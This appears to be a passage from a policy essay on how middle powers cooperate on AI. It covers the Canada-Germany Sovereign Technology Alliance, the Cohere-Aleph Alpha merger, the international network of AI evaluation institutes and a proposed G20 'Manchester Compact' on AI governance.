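Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance in Munich on 14 February 2026 and signed a declaration of intent on AI the same day. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists computing power, research, commercial use and training as areas for cooperation. It also mentions possible work with LawZero, a Canadian non-profit that Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design. Of these, the work with LawZero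 would be the most useful for safety.

The alliance has mostly produced further statements. The two countries announced a Digital Alliance in December 2025, and Government of Canada's *Joint statement by Canada's Minister Solomon and Germany's Minister Wildberger* (2025) named the February declaration as one of the Digital Alliance's first planned results. In April 2026 Finland agreed to explore joining, according to Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026). Declarations can help officials get to know each other and find projects worth funding. But a country could leave this alliance without losing anything, so membership is weak evidence of how it would behave in an expensive project.

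### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Companies have gone further than the governments. On 24 April 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announced that they would combine. Hemmadi (2026) reported that both governments backed the deal and that the new company would keep Cohere's name, Canadian headquarters and Canadian ownership. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (Schwarz Digits, 2026) announced €500 million (about $600 million) in financing from Schwarz Digits' parent, the Schwarz Group, a German retailer that owned a large stake in Aleph Alpha.

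Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* describes the deal between Cohere and Aleph Alpha as in effect a takeover by Cohere, though the companies called it an alliance. Aleph Alpha's base in Heidelberg remains a research centre. In October Cohere (2026) announced the first part of a funding round that it hoped would reach C$7 billion (€4.7 billion). The Schwarz Group led the round, and the Canadian government and Nvidia also invested. Canada had already promised up to C$240 million towards a C$725 million computing project for Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's *Strategic Response Fund*. The project uses a data centre in Ontario run with CoreWeave, an American company.

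A takeover makes it harder for a country to back out than a declaration does. France could pull its computer company out of Unidata because that company still existed separately, but Germany can't easily take Aleph Alpha back out of Cohere. The drawback is that only one country gets the headquarters. Germany's influence now comes mostly through the Schwarz Group, an investor that wants to run Cohere's models in its own cloud and whose interests may not always match the German government's.

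The deal hardly changed the number of competitors at the frontier, because Aleph Alpha had already given up building large language models, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, intends to compete with the leaders, but even the full C$7 billion would be only about a hundredth of Leicht's estimate. The merger is a useful example of how to combine two national champions, but it is weak evidence that middle powers could build a frontier laboratory.

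### A network of testers

National evaluation bodies have cooperated since 2024 through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. When it first met in San Francisco that November, its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

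The network has no treaty and can't order anyone to test a model. Its most practical work has been joint exercises, in which institutes run similar tests, some in different languages, and compare the results. This makes it easier for countries to rely on each other's work.

Cooperation of this kind is much easier to sustain than a joint laboratory. If one country leaves, the others keep their methods and results, so members don't need to trust each other nearly as much. It also costs little, and an institute that finds a new danger has little reason to keep the warning from its allies. The network's weakness is that it doesn't guarantee members access to models. Membership gave Britain no right to test Anthropic's newest model in September 2026, and if the United States withdrew, the network would lose the member with the best access to frontier developers.

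In April, Liz Kendall said that Britain would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She added that this shouldn't weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

### The Manchester Compact

The broadest proposal is the "Manchester Compact", an agreement that British prime minister Burnham wants to reach during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and making sure people benefit from the technology.

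The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a serious agreement there would reach nearly all frontier developers. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. Britain may have to choose between a vague text that everyone accepts and a stricter one that only some countries sign. Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) favours "coalitions of the willing", including during Britain's G20 presidency.

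A smaller coalition couldn't command American or Chinese companies, but its members could make promises about their own conduct. They could share reports of serious incidents, accept each other's test results, and refuse to buy a frontier model for government use until one of their evaluation bodies had tested it. The last promise would revive the purchasing rule from the AI Sentinel proposal, which one country was too small to enforce. Each government would still be tempted to make an exception for a model that its hospitals or army wanted badly. Members could strengthen the promise by publishing which models they bought and which tests those models had passed, so that the others could see whether anyone had broken it.
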